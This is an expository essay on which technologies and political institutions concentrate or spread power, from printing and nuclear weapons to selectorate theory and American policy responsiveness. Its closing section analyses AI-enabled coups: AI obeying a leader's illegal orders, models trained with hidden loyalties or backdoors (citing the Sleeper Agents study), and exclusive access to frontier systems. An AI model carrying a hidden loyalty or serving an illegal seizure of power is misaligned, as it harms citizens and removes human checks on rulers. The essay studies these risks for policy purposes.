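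The printing press spread power because printers were hard to stop. A press needed few workers, so printers didn't have the leverage that conscripts had through their numbers. But a merchant could finance a press, and trained craftsmen took their skills with them when they moved. Within about fifty years of Gutenberg's first books in the 1450s, more than 200 European towns had presses. The emperor Charles V banned Martin Luther's writings in 1521, but many German princes and cities ignored the ban, and their printers kept working.

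Stronger or more united governments controlled printing more successfully. The English Crown confined presses to London and the two university towns in 1586, and England kept some form of licensing for most of the time until 1695. In the Ottoman Empire, Muslim printers did not begin publishing books in Arabic script until the 1720s. A technology that is easy to copy can therefore stay rare where one authority can find and punish everyone who copies it. Printing also made governing easier, because officials could issue the same law or tax form across a whole country.

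Whether a technology concentrates power or spreads it can change as the technology develops. Steam presses in the nineteenth century made newspapers much cheaper to read but more expensive to start, which favoured large publishers. Radio sets were also cheap, but few people controlled transmitters, and Orwell complained that a medium once expected to bring nations together had cut them off from one another. Computing, by contrast, became less centralised. *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay on AI and decentralisation, recalls that in the 1960s computers were large machines from companies such as IBM, and that many on the left regarded them as part of the military-industrial complex. Californian hobbyists who wanted small, cheap machines helped to start the movement that led to the Apple II and the personal computer. The essay adds that AI systems are now getting bigger and more expensive.

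### Factories and the vote

Early factories gave their owners a great deal of power over workers. Friedrich Engels, whom Winner quotes, thought that steam machinery imposed a discipline harsher than any small employer's, and that it would do so under socialism too. Marx expected modern industry to undermine the old hierarchy of jobs. British law backed the owners at first. Parliament banned workers' combinations in 1799 and 1800 and lifted the ban only in 1824. Real wages lagged well behind output until about the 1840s.

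Factories also brought thousands of workers together in towns where they could organise, and a strike could leave expensive machinery idle. The right to vote spread slowly, and after the Reform Act of 1832 only about one man in five had it in England and Wales. By 1884 about three in five men in the United Kingdom could vote, and in 1918 the vote went to all men over 21 and most women over 30. Historians disagree about how much of this expansion came from fear of revolt, competition between parties or the demands of war, and each seems to have mattered at some point.

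Industrialisation alone did not spread political power. Imperial Germany industrialised quickly and let all adult men vote for its parliament from 1871, but the parliament could not dismiss the chancellor. The Soviet Union industrialised under a dictatorship that crushed independent unions. In Winner's terms, large-scale industry was compatible with very different political orders. Workers could press for a share of power by stopping production, but only where the government let them organise or could not prevent it.

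### From one nuclear state to nine

Nuclear weapons are a better test of Orwell's view, because he made a forecast about them. The United States had a monopoly for only four years, until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Britain followed in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964, and Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea came later. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, two or three times as many as Orwell thought could build them. North Korea is among the world's poorer countries, so the cost of building a bomb has clearly fallen. Even so, nuclear states remain a small minority of the world's nearly 200 states.

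The Nation's *Atom Bomb* (1945) put the cost of the first bombs at $2 billion, the same as nine days of war. The United States could afford that, but most countries could not. The basic science spread quickly, through published physics and Soviet spies, but enriched uranium and plutonium were much harder to obtain because making them takes large plants that are difficult to hide. Governments also deliberately limited the number of countries with the bomb. Under a 1968 treaty, almost every state without the bomb agreed not to build one. Scientists who had worked on the first bomb also campaigned for international control of the technology.

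Orwell was right that the great powers would avoid fighting one another directly, but badly wrong about the people they ruled. Dozens of colonies won independence in the following decades, and guerrillas with rifles and mines outlasted nuclear powers in Vietnam and Afghanistan. He also did not foresee that a super-state might collapse, as the Los Angeles Times' *Orwell’s 5 greatest essays* (2013) points out. When the Soviet Union collapsed, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet warheads on their territory.

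Even when only the United States had nuclear weapons, they did not give it control over the Soviet Union. Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948, before the Soviet Union had a bomb. The bomb concentrated power most within nuclear states, over the single decision of whether to use it. An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent.

### How much room competition leaves for choice

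The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson emphasize institutions far more than the properties of machines. In *Power and Progress* (2023), they argue that technology benefits most people only if it makes workers more useful to employers and workers have enough power to claim part of the gain. Suppose ten workers make 100 shirts a day, and a new machine lets five workers make 120. Output per worker rises from 10 shirts to 24. But if a sixth worker would add only one shirt, the owner has no reason to hire one or raise anyone's wages. An invention that gave each worker new tasks could raise output by the same amount and make employers compete for staff. Acemoglu and Johnson hold that the people who direct research and investment choose between these paths, and that unions, voters and laws can change their choice.

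The cotton gin is strong evidence that a cheap technology can still concentrate power. Eli Whitney's 1793 machine, which separates cotton fibre from seeds, was cheap and so easy to copy that he earned little from his patent. It made slave-grown cotton far more profitable, although Orwell's reasoning that cheap, simple weapons favour ordinary people would imply that it should have helped small farmers. The number of enslaved people in the United States grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to almost 4 million in 1860. Cotton needed many workers, but enslaved people had no right to leave or refuse work, so the demand for their labour gave them almost no power.

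Those who think some technologies require concentrated power reply that competition leaves few choices. The business historian Alfred Chandler, whom Winner discusses, found that traditional family firms mostly could not run railways, refineries and similar systems, which needed large hierarchies of managers. A firm that refused to grow would have lost to one that grew. Winner mentions car assembly teams in Sweden and worker-managed plants in Yugoslavia as possible alternatives, but leaves open whether they could do as well.

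States face harsher competition than firms, because a state that loses may cease to exist. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, Japan let its gunmaking stagnate for two centuries, which was safe while no rival threatened it. American warships arrived in 1853, and by 1873 a new government had introduced universal conscription. Governments under military threat were also more likely to take control of railways, according to data that Onorato and his co-authors use. In a large sample of countries, private owners held 93 percent of track in 1860 and 74 percent in 1900.

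Competition seems to influence whether people adopt a technology more than who gains from it. Britain built railways early but, protected by the sea and a large navy, did without conscription until 1916. Acemoglu and Johnson's argument is strong where a country can tax, regulate or share the gains from a technology without falling behind a dangerous rival. It is weaker where such measures would slow the country down, unless its rivals accept the same limits, as many states did with nuclear weapons. Winner adds that people are freest to choose when they first introduce a technology, before investment and habit have fixed its form.

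### The five properties compared

High entry costs, large economies of scale and output that is easy to seize tend to concentrate power. Easy copying and a need for many people tend to spread it, but the need for people spreads power only if they can refuse to work or fight. The enslaved people who grew cotton for the gin and the conscripts in dictatorships' armies usually could not. The scores below are rough judgements. For weapons, "ease of seizing output" means how easily someone could take the weapons themselves.

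| Technology | Cost of entry | Economies of scale | Ease of copying | Ease of seizing output | People needed | Effect on power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storable grain | Low | Moderate, in storage and defence | High | High | Many | Probably concentrated it, through taxation |
| Muskets | Low | Low | High | High | Many | Mixed: revolutions, but also conquest and slave trading |
| Early printing | Moderate | Low | High | Low, once people had read the books | Few | Mostly spread it, less so under strict licensing |
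| Cotton gin | Low | Low | High | High | Many, without the right to refuse | Concentrated it in slaveholders |
| Factories | High | High | Moderate | High | Many | Concentrated it at first, later helped to spread it in some countries |
| Railways in war | Very high | High | Moderate | High | Millions of soldiers | Mixed: stronger states, sometimes with wider rights |
| Nuclear weapons | Very high | High | Low | Low, because of heavy guarding | Many to build, few to launch | Concentrated it in a few states and a few leaders |
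| Personal computers | Low for users | High in making chips | High for software | Low | Few | Spread access to computing |

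## How democracies differ from other systems in who rules

Political institutions affect whether soldiers and workers can refuse a ruler, because they determine whose support the ruler needs. *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow, builds a general theory of government on this idea. The selectorate is everyone with a formal say in choosing a leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office. In a democracy, the selectorate is the electorate and the winning coalition is roughly half of those who vote. In a military junta, the selectorate may be the senior officers and the winning coalition a few generals.

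### Private rewards and public goods

Selectorate theory assumes that leaders want above all to stay in office, and that rivals are always trying to replace them. A leader can spend on private goods that only supporters receive, such as cash or contracts, or on public goods that everyone enjoys, such as clean water. Harvard Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability*, a talk on the theory, explains that the leader must pay the coalition of supporters just enough to stop its members defecting to a rival.

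Suppose a country of 150,000 people has a yearly budget of $100 million. If the leader spends it all on water and clinics, each resident gets benefits worth $3,000. A leader who needs only five generals could instead give each of them $20 million, and no general would prefer the clinics. A leader who needs 50,000 of the country's 99,999 voters could give each supporter only $2,000, so they would rather have the clinics. Private rewards win more support as long as

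B / W > g

where B is the budget, W the size of the coalition and g the value of the public goods to each member. In this country the balance tips at a coalition of about 33,000. The leader's character plays no part in the result.

Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors illustrate this with Leopold II, who was king of Belgium and personal ruler of the Congo at the same time. In Belgium he depended on a parliament and a growing electorate, and the country's governments expanded schooling and restricted child labour. In the Congo he depended on little more than his private army, which enforced rubber quotas by killing and mutilating people. The ruler was the same in both places, but much else differed, and racism and distance also made the atrocities easier to commit and to hide.

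### Why a small coalition can be so loyal

A ruler with a small coalition is safest when many other people could replace its members. According to *Policy Failure and Political Survival*, a larger selectorate makes current supporters more afraid of being left out of future coalitions, so the leader can do less for them and still survive.

In the example, a rival might offer the five generals the same $100 million. Once in power, though, the rival would need five supporters, and not necessarily those five. If the selectorate consists of ten generals, each defector has one chance in two of a place worth $20 million, so defecting is worth $10 million on average. The ruler can keep all five loyal for a little over $50 million and pocket the rest. But if the rival could choose supporters from all 99,999 adults, as in a one-party state with mass membership and rigged elections, each general's chance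 falls to about one in 20,000. Defecting is then worth only about $1,000. In general, with a selectorate of size S, it is worth

(W / S) × (B / W) = B / S

A real ruler would have to pay far more than $1,000, because generals have guns and a rival can offer a bonus for help in seizing power. The calculation still shows why a dictator might welcome a huge ruling party whose members have almost no influence.

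Loyalty is much weaker in the coalition of 50,000. Its members get water and clinics whoever governs, so they lose little by switching to a rival who promises to run the clinics better. The leader has to spend nearly the whole budget well to keep them, and may lose office anyway.

### How well the theory fits the evidence

The researchers who proposed the theory found that larger coalitions were associated with more public goods and less corruption, and that leaders with small coalitions tended to stay in power longer even when their policies failed. They scored coalition size on a five-step scale rather than counting members, using features such as whether the military ruled and how openly a country chose its chief executive. Measures of democracy use much the same features, so it is hard to tell whether coalition size or some other part of democracy explains the results. Kevin Clarke and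 Randall Stone argued in 2008 that the original analysis had incorrectly separated the effect of coalition size from that of democracy, and that most of the results disappeared with a direct control for democracy. The original researchers reanalysed the data and reported that many results survived.

*Winning Coalition Size and Economic Performance* (Hanson and Gallagher, 2012) examines a difficult case, the "developmental states" of East Asia. South Korea and Taiwan grew fast and spread schooling widely under rulers who answered to few people. Dangerous neighbours may have given those rulers a reason to want educated workers and a strong economy. Studies linking democracy to lower child mortality had often left out successful dictatorships because their data were missing. When Michael Ross corrected for this in 2006, he found that democracy had little or no effect.

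In its basic form, the theory also neglects people outside the selectorate, who cannot vote but can revolt.

### Why elites conceded the vote

In a 2000 paper and in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson asked why the rich in nineteenth-century Europe let poorer people vote when those voters could then tax them. Their explanation centres on the threat of revolt. An elite that fears revolution could raise wages or hand out bread and keep its power, but the poor are organised enough to threaten revolt only occasionally, and once the danger passes the elite has no reason to continue these concessions.

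Suppose a revolution would bring the poor 20 a year permanently, after allowing for the destruction, but they can credibly threaten one in only one year out of ten. If the elite promises them 50 a year, they can expect to receive it only in the years when they can threaten revolution. That averages 5 a year, so they do better by revolting. The right to vote would let them help set taxes every year. If that is worth 30 a year to them, they accept it, and the elite prefers losing 30 a year to losing everything. But an elite will choose repression instead if it costs less than granting the vote.

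British history fits this reasonably well. Earl Grey, the prime minister who carried the Reform Act of 1832, said that he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found in 2015 that places close to the rural riots of 1830 and 1831 were more likely to elect politicians who supported reform. Acemoglu and Robinson explain the absence of democracy in Germany by arguing that the socialist movement there was so strong and permanent that workers could believe in a welfare state without controlling the government. But this means that a strong threat can explain both democracy and its absence.

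Fear of revolt explains other extensions of the vote less well. Women gained the vote in many countries around the First World War, though few men expected them to stage an armed uprising. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico proposed in 2004 that part of the British elite wanted a larger electorate because politicians with more voters to please would have to replace patronage with public goods such as sewers. This is the same logic as with the 50,000 voters, except that the elite chose the larger coalition for its own benefit.

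The vote is also a less durable promise than the argument suggests. In Argentina and many other countries, elites later supported coups that took the vote away. The promise lasts only while elites have much to lose by breaking it, which usually requires parties, unions or courts that can resist them.

### A power elite or competing groups

Even a secure right to vote may not give voters much control over policy. The American sociologist C. Wright Mills argued in *The Power Elite* (1956) that the heads of large corporations, the armed forces and the executive branch made the country's most important decisions, such as whether to go to war. These leaders came from similar backgrounds and moved between top posts in the three institutions. Mills placed Congress and the interest groups that lobbied it at the middle levels of power, where they bargained over lesser matters.

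Robert Dahl objected that Mills had shown who held high positions without showing that they got their way. He wrote in 1958 that to prove an elite rules, one must find a series of important decisions on which its preferences differ from other people's, and show that it regularly wins. In *Who Governs?* (1961), Dahl examined decisions on urban redevelopment, schools and party nominations in New Haven, Connecticut. Power was unequal, but no single group held it all. Different people had influence in each area, and officials had to anticipate what voters would tolerate.

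Dahl's method misses issues that never come up for decision. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz pointed out in 1962 that the powerful may win by keeping a proposal off the agenda, leaving no vote or quarrel to study. Domhoff later re-examined New Haven and concluded that businessmen and Yale University had shaped the redevelopment plans more than Dahl realised. A study of one city also cannot settle a dispute about the national decisions that concerned Mills.

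### What 1,779 policy questions showed

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014), published half a century later, is the best-known attempt to apply something like Dahl's test to national policy. Gilens and Page used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a specific change in federal policy. They estimated support at the 50th income percentile, to represent average citizens, and at the 90th (about $146,000 a year per household in 2012 dollars), to represent economic elites. They also compared how many powerful interest groups supported and opposed each change, counting mild positions as half. Then they checked whether the government had adopted the change within four years.

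The table gives their coefficients, first with each measure on its own and then with all of them in one regression, which estimates each measure's effect while holding the others constant.

| Whose preferences | On its own | All together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

The estimate of 0.03 for average citizens has a standard error of 0.08, so it is indistinguishable from zero. With the other measures at neutral, a policy change had an 18 percent chance of adoption when one in five affluent people favoured it and a 45 percent chance when four in five did. The chance stayed near 30 percent however many average citizens favoured the change. Business groups had nearly twice the influence of mass-membership groups such as unions, mainly because more of them took part on each issue.

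According to Gilens and Page, average citizens often get what they want, but only by coincidence, because affluent citizens often want the same things. The three measures together explain only about 7 percent of the variation in what the government adopted. Inertia may explain much of the rest, since even changes that 80 percent of the public favoured passed only 43 percent of the time.

### Who wins when the rich and the middle disagree

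The two groups have such similar views that it is very hard to separate their influence. The raw correlation between their views is 0.94, so the regression depends heavily on small differences and on how the researchers correct for measurement error. Bashir (2015) used simulations to argue that the method tends to underestimate the influence of average citizens.

Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?* (2017), counted how often each group got its way in the same data. Majorities of the rich and the middle agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 questions, or 89.6 percent. On the other 185, the rich got the outcome they wanted 98 times (53 percent) and the middle 87 times (47 percent). Not every win for the rich was conservative. For example, a majority of them supported access to the abortion pill RU-486, which the middle opposed.

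However, a nearly even split does not show equal influence, because coin tosses would produce one too. In 107 of the 185 disagreements, the middle wanted to keep things as they were. If the government had adopted none of the changes, the middle would have won 58 percent of the time without influencing anyone. The adoption rates are more informative, and they show that the rich had a real advantage but far from total control. Changes that only the rich favoured passed 37 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for changes that only the middle favoured.

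Peter Enns, a political scientist at Cornell University, has questioned whether the disagreements between the middle class and the affluent matter much. His *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015) found that the two groups' support differed by ten points or less on 82 percent of questions. Even where it differed by more, both groups tended to like the same policies best. A government that followed the middle class and ignored the affluent would therefore have produced much the same laws. Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* that policy does not match middle-class preferences closely enough to leave people satisfied. Getting what one wants is also different from being able to insist on it, and the difference would become obvious if the affluent changed their minds.

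*How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns 2026) goes further and criticizes a method Gilens used in earlier work. Gilens had examined only questions on which two income groups differed by more than ten points, and had found that the views of the poor made no difference. An invented example shows how this can mislead, through what statisticians call Simpson's paradox. Suppose that, of the policies the affluent like more than the poor do, 40 percent pass when few poor people support them and 50 percent pass when half do. Of the policies the poor like more, 25 percent pass when half of the poor support them and 40 percent pass when nearly all do. Support from the poor raises the adoption rate in both sets. But if the sets are equally large and a researcher pools them, the adoption rate is 40 percent at low support, about 38 percent in the middle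 and 40 percent at high support, which makes it look as if the poor have no influence.

Enns simulated 1,000 datasets in which the poor and the affluent had equal influence. Gilens's method typically gave coefficients of −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, very close to the 0.02 and 0.46 in the real data. When Enns gave one group all the influence in further simulations, the corrected method wrongly showed both groups having influence. He concludes that these data cannot show which income group policy follows, not that the groups have equal influence.

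When Enns treated the public as a single group, its views predicted policy at least as well as those of business groups did. That is good evidence against the idea that only organised business matters. It doesn't rule out influence by the affluent alone, because their views correlate with the whole public's at 0.95.

One inequality remains in the corrected results. At the same level of support among the poor, a policy was more likely to pass if the affluent liked it better than the poor did. In a blog exchange, *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated…"?* (2026), the interviewer suggested this sounded close to what Gilens had said all along. Enns answered that the advantage, if it is one, works by a different mechanism. Politicians may be following billionaires, large companies or their own convictions, which happen to be closer to the views of the affluent.

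None of these studies measured the very rich. Enns notes that the 90th percentile of income in 2022 was $155,000, about what two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, earn together. The survey questions also cover only issues prominent enough for a national poll, so they would rarely include a tax break for a single company, the kind of prize that Olson would expect a small group to fight hardest for.

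### Democracies that are losing their checks

Elections give voters a way to remove leaders, but between elections legislatures and courts have to restrain them. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg measures both elections and these restraints, using the judgements of more than 4,200 scholars and other experts. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025. Some countries are close to the line between the two, so the number of democracies could be from 74 to 95.

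The decline is clearest among liberal democracies, which combine free elections with strong courts, legislatures and civil liberties. Their number fell from 45 in 2009 to 31 in 2025, and 7 percent of the world's people now live in one. Over the past decade, legislative constraints on the executive weakened substantially in 21 countries and strengthened in four.

The United States lost its status as a liberal democracy in 2025, for the first time in more than fifty years. On a scale from 0 to 1, its score for legislative constraints fell from 0.86 to 0.61, the lowest in over a century, and its score for judicial constraints fell from 0.90 to 0.84. Nord and colleagues attribute the legislative decline to a Republican Congress that ceded powers to a Republican president. Congress kept its formal authority, but that authority does little to constrain a president when members don't want to use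 it.

These scores depend on the judgement of experts, who can be swayed by a shared mood. Anne Meng and Andrew Little argued in 2024 that more objective signs, such as how often governments lose elections, showed little global decline in democracy. Their evidence predates the changes in America in 2025, and the American election scores for 2025 still reflect the 2024 vote. In November 2026 American voters gave both houses of Congress to the opposition Democrats, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* by the law firm WilmerHale. Voters could evidently still remove a legislature that had stopped restraining the president.

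### How large the difference is

Democracies and dictatorships differ most in how many people a leader must satisfy, and in who can remove a leader who fails. An American president needs tens of millions of votes, while a junta leader may need the support of only a dozen officers, and might need fewer if machines replaced soldiers and officials. Milan Svolik examined 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed about two-thirds of them, and popular uprisings only about a tenth. In a working democracy, millions of voters can dismiss a government without violence, even if a few people run each party.

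Democracy's effect on how people live is smaller and less certain. Acemoglu, Robinson and two co-authors estimated in 2019 that becoming a democracy raises income per person by about 20 percent over 25 years. That is substantial, but South Korea's income grew several times over under military rule. Findings conflict on whether democracy reduces child mortality.

The difference between democracies and other systems is hardest to see in individual laws. When rich and middle-income Americans disagreed, policy changes that only the rich wanted were 11 percentage points more likely to pass than those that only the middle wanted. Nobody has made a comparable count for billionaires. The evidence that voters can dismiss a government is much stronger than the evidence that they influence what it does between elections.

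## How AI could let a few people rule without the cooperation of others

A defeated government leaves office because soldiers, police and officials stop obeying it. They can also stop an unelected ruler. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin, and the nationalist politician Wolfgang Kapp declared himself chancellor. Officials ignored his orders, the central bank refused him money, and a general strike cut off water, electricity and transport. Kapp's troops held the capital, but he could not govern without their cooperation and gave up after four days.

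Rulers have always needed many people to work for them, and those people can refuse. Very capable AI could do the work instead. If it is aligned, meaning that it reliably does what the people directing it intend, it will not refuse unless someone has designed it to. A ruler with enough of it could then do without almost everyone's consent. In terms of selectorate theory, the winning coalition could shrink to the few people who control the AI.

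### The work that people can refuse

A plot that needs many people is likely to fail even if few of them object. Suppose that seizing power takes 100 officers, and that each has a 5 percent chance of warning the government. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody warns it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. If machines replace 90 of the officers, the chance rises to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. Real officers influence one another, so refusals tend to cluster. A large plot can therefore succeed more often than this calculation implies, but one public refusal can also set off many others.

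Rulers' need for other people's cooperation is a safeguard that AI would remove, but it has often failed. Stalin's camps, for example, kept running although they were often short of guards. The need for cooperation has, however, more reliably limited how badly, and for how long, rulers can mistreat the people they depend on.

Software can probably take over the work of clerks, analysts and censors well before robots can replace soldiers or electricians. Until then, the people left in essential jobs would each have more leverage, because the automated parts of the system would stop without them. But there would be fewer of them, so a ruler could choose, pay and watch them much more easily.

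The argument applies to elected leaders too. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein (2025) argues that human limitations constrained earlier expansions of presidential power, and that AI removes those constraints. An American president cannot personally supervise some two million civilian employees, so they have some discretion in carrying out orders. Even if AI didn't replace these employees, it could read every file and report every departure from instructions.

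### Loyal AI, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a few people might use AI to seize power without the cooperation of others in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. They identify three risk factors: AI loyal to an institution's leaders, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

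AI that is loyal to a leader is dangerous when a head of government, a general or a company chief uses it to replace staff and it follows that person's orders even when they are illegal. Human staff given such orders can resign, leak documents or appeal to a court. The replacement could begin innocently, because employers want software that follows instructions, and the difference between obeying the office and obeying the person may not be apparent until the two conflict.

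Someone who helps build an AI system could deliberately give it a hidden loyalty, training it to behave normally while secretly serving that person's interests. If armies and ministries then adopted the system, the loyalty would come with it. AI that helps build its own successors might also pass the loyalty on to them. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) compares a government that relied on AI loyal to a company's chief executive to one staffed entirely by foreign double agents.

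There is some evidence that building hidden loyalties into AI models is technically possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour, which persisted most in the largest models. A useful hidden loyalty would be harder to build than a reaction to a date, because it would have to work in situations its designer had not foreseen and stay hidden from buyers with strong reasons to look for it.

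A few people with exclusive access to the most advanced AI might command the equivalent of many thousands of experts in strategy, hacking and weapons design, while the defenders and everyone else used much weaker systems. According to 80,000 Hours, many people believe that within a decade the leading AI projects will be able to run millions of superintelligent systems, which are AIs that far exceed the best human experts in nearly all intellectual work.

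Parliaments and courts can see a government replacing its officials with AI, and can object while people still enforce their decisions. They may never notice an AI that is secretly loyal to someone, or one that has not been released. Better alignment does not solve this problem by itself, since an AI that reliably follows its owner is a better tool for a coup than one that does not. Making an AI follow instructions reliably is separate from choosing whose instructions it follows and whether it will break the law for them.

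### Losing influence without a plot

People could also lose their influence without anyone trying to seize power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people's interests fairly well mainly because they depend on people's work. Citizens steer them deliberately by voting and choosing what to buy. But a government that needs taxpayers and recruits also has its own reasons to educate them and keep them healthy, even if its constitution doesn't require it. The paper suggests that this dependence may matter more than voting, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

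AI could make governments less dependent on their citizens. About four-fifths of US federal revenue comes from individual income and payroll taxes, most of it on pay for work. If AI did most of the work, the government would have to tax the profits from AI instead, and would have more reason to please the companies earning them than to improve schools. Automated police would fire on a crowd even when human officers might refuse, and better surveillance could prevent the crowd from gathering. Laws that AI drafted and interpreted might become too complex for citizens to challenge without using AI themselves.

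Each of these changes could have an ordinary justification. AI may be cheaper than officials and less corrupt, and a country that refuses it may fall behind a military rival. Companies would face the same pressure to adopt AI, and could then use their profits to lobby against restrictions.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income would move the problem elsewhere. Citizens who once funded the state would depend on it for their living, so they would lose leverage over the government while it gained leverage over them. Asking the state to protect people from AI propaganda has a similar drawback, because it gives officials more control over what people hear.

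Their main historical parallel is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and needs little tax from its citizens. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found in 2011 that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Norway was a secure democracy before it found oil, and remained one. The effect may therefore depend heavily on timing. Rulers who get rich before they face strong checks can use the money to prevent them, while established institutions may survive the same windfall.

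Pensioners are another awkward case for the theory. Most produce little that governments need, yet politicians in rich democracies take great care not to offend them. Kulveit and colleagues could reasonably answer that pensioners' votes count only because working people still run the elections, courts and police. But if so, the vote may protect people even when most of them no longer have jobs, as long as humans still enforce the result.

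*Gradual Disempowerment* describes extreme scenarios in which even presidents and company owners rely on AI decisions they cannot follow, so nobody rules in any ordinary sense. It does not predict that a few people will end up in charge, and it supports the concentration claim mainly for the transition, when the owners of AI and the officials who direct it would gain influence as everyone else lost it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of this kind for assuming that technical progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. Mass unemployment, for example, might lead voters to restrict AI while their votes still counted.

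AI could also help citizens hold their rulers to account. The economist Lionel Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, imagines citizens using AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and against their earlier statements. This would reduce the effort of staying informed, which is one reason members of large organisations remain passive. It would help most where citizens can still punish politicians for what they discover. Page also describes a darker scenario that resembles Orwell's *1984*.

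### How a small lead could grow

Exclusive access depends on one group staying well ahead of its rivals. Cotra notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the past couple of years. This does not reassure her, because the same few months could mean a much larger gap in capability if AI greatly accelerated AI research.

If capability doubles at a steady rate and a follower takes the same path as the leader some months later, the leader's advantage is

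advantage = 2^(gap in months / months per doubling)

With a three-month gap and a yearly doubling, this gives 2^(3/12), or about 1.2, so the leader is 20 percent ahead. If capability doubles every month, the same gap gives 2³, so the leader is eight times as capable. The table also includes a gap of six and a half months and a doubling time of five and a half months. That doubling time comes from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which estimates how fast the best closed models are improving at longer tasks. Closed models are those whose developers keep the trained parameters private.

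| Gap | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 | 1.5 | 8 |
| 6.5 months | 1.5 | 2.3 | about 90 |

These factors are easy to misread because capability has no natural unit. An AI that can complete tasks eight times as long does not give its owner eight times as much power. The added capability might make no difference in a contest that depends on soldiers and fuel, or it might be enough to break into an opponent's computers.

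The formula also shows that a faster pace alone does not make the advantage grow forever. If the follower starts doubling monthly three months after the leader, the advantage settles at 8. A permanent lead requires something more, such as the leader using those three months to sabotage its rivals, buy up the supply of chips or win the government's protection. Or the follower might never enter the fast period. If the leader doubled monthly for half a year while the follower still doubled yearly, an advantage of 1.2 would grow to more than 50.

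AI appears to have begun speeding up AI research. In *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, rahulxyz (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as writing that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. rahulxyz advises readers to ignore what AI companies say about risk, because they keep releasing stronger models while calling for restraint. Amodei's account is still useful evidence because he can see his own company's research, though a company also benefits from appearing to lead a revolution.

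A shortage of chips may keep the pace well below monthly doubling. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* for November, report that the amount of new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months. Researchers can make better use of the chips they have, and AI could help, but they must still test their ideas, sometimes with very large experiments. Nobody knows how far better methods can make up for a lack of chips.

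A company with a large lead in software would then have to turn it into power over people. Cotra thinks a company with exclusive access to superintelligent labour could plausibly develop weapons that threaten the US military. But besides designing the weapons, the company would need materials, factories and tests, and a government would know where its data centres were and could cut their power. The government's advantage would be much less secure if its own army and police relied on the company's AI, which Cotra also considers possible. She proposes rules to prevent such a lead from becoming unaccountable power, including a requirement that companies sell any model they use internally.

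### Rivals and models that anyone can download

The leading AI companies are currently close in capability. In the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first on a capability index from the research group Epoch AI, and that Google, with Gemini 4 Argon, was closer to the top than it had been since February. In November, Anthropic took the record with Claude Fable 5.2. While positions change this often, no company can count on having the only system that can attack or defend at the highest level.

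Open-weight models spread capability further, because anyone can download their trained parameters and run them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures their lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of general benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. A closed model had reached that score 93 days earlier, and the best closed model had since reached 368. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind closed models.

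The lag depends partly on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grew by a day each day after that. Three earlier models that Raschka names were between 71 and 130 days behind at release, and Amazon Ergo was 175 days behind, so there has been no steady trend since 2024. Mozilla puts the lag on long tasks at about 4.4 months, but finds that open models have been doubling every 3.9 months, against 5.5 for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months, though a few strong releases can change such trends quickly.

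Cybersecurity matters more to a struggle for power than most general skills do, and open-weight models seem to lag further behind closed ones in it. Barry compared GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model of October 2026, with earlier closed models on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index and estimated a lag of six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Barry's estimate predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, so the gap may since have narrowed.

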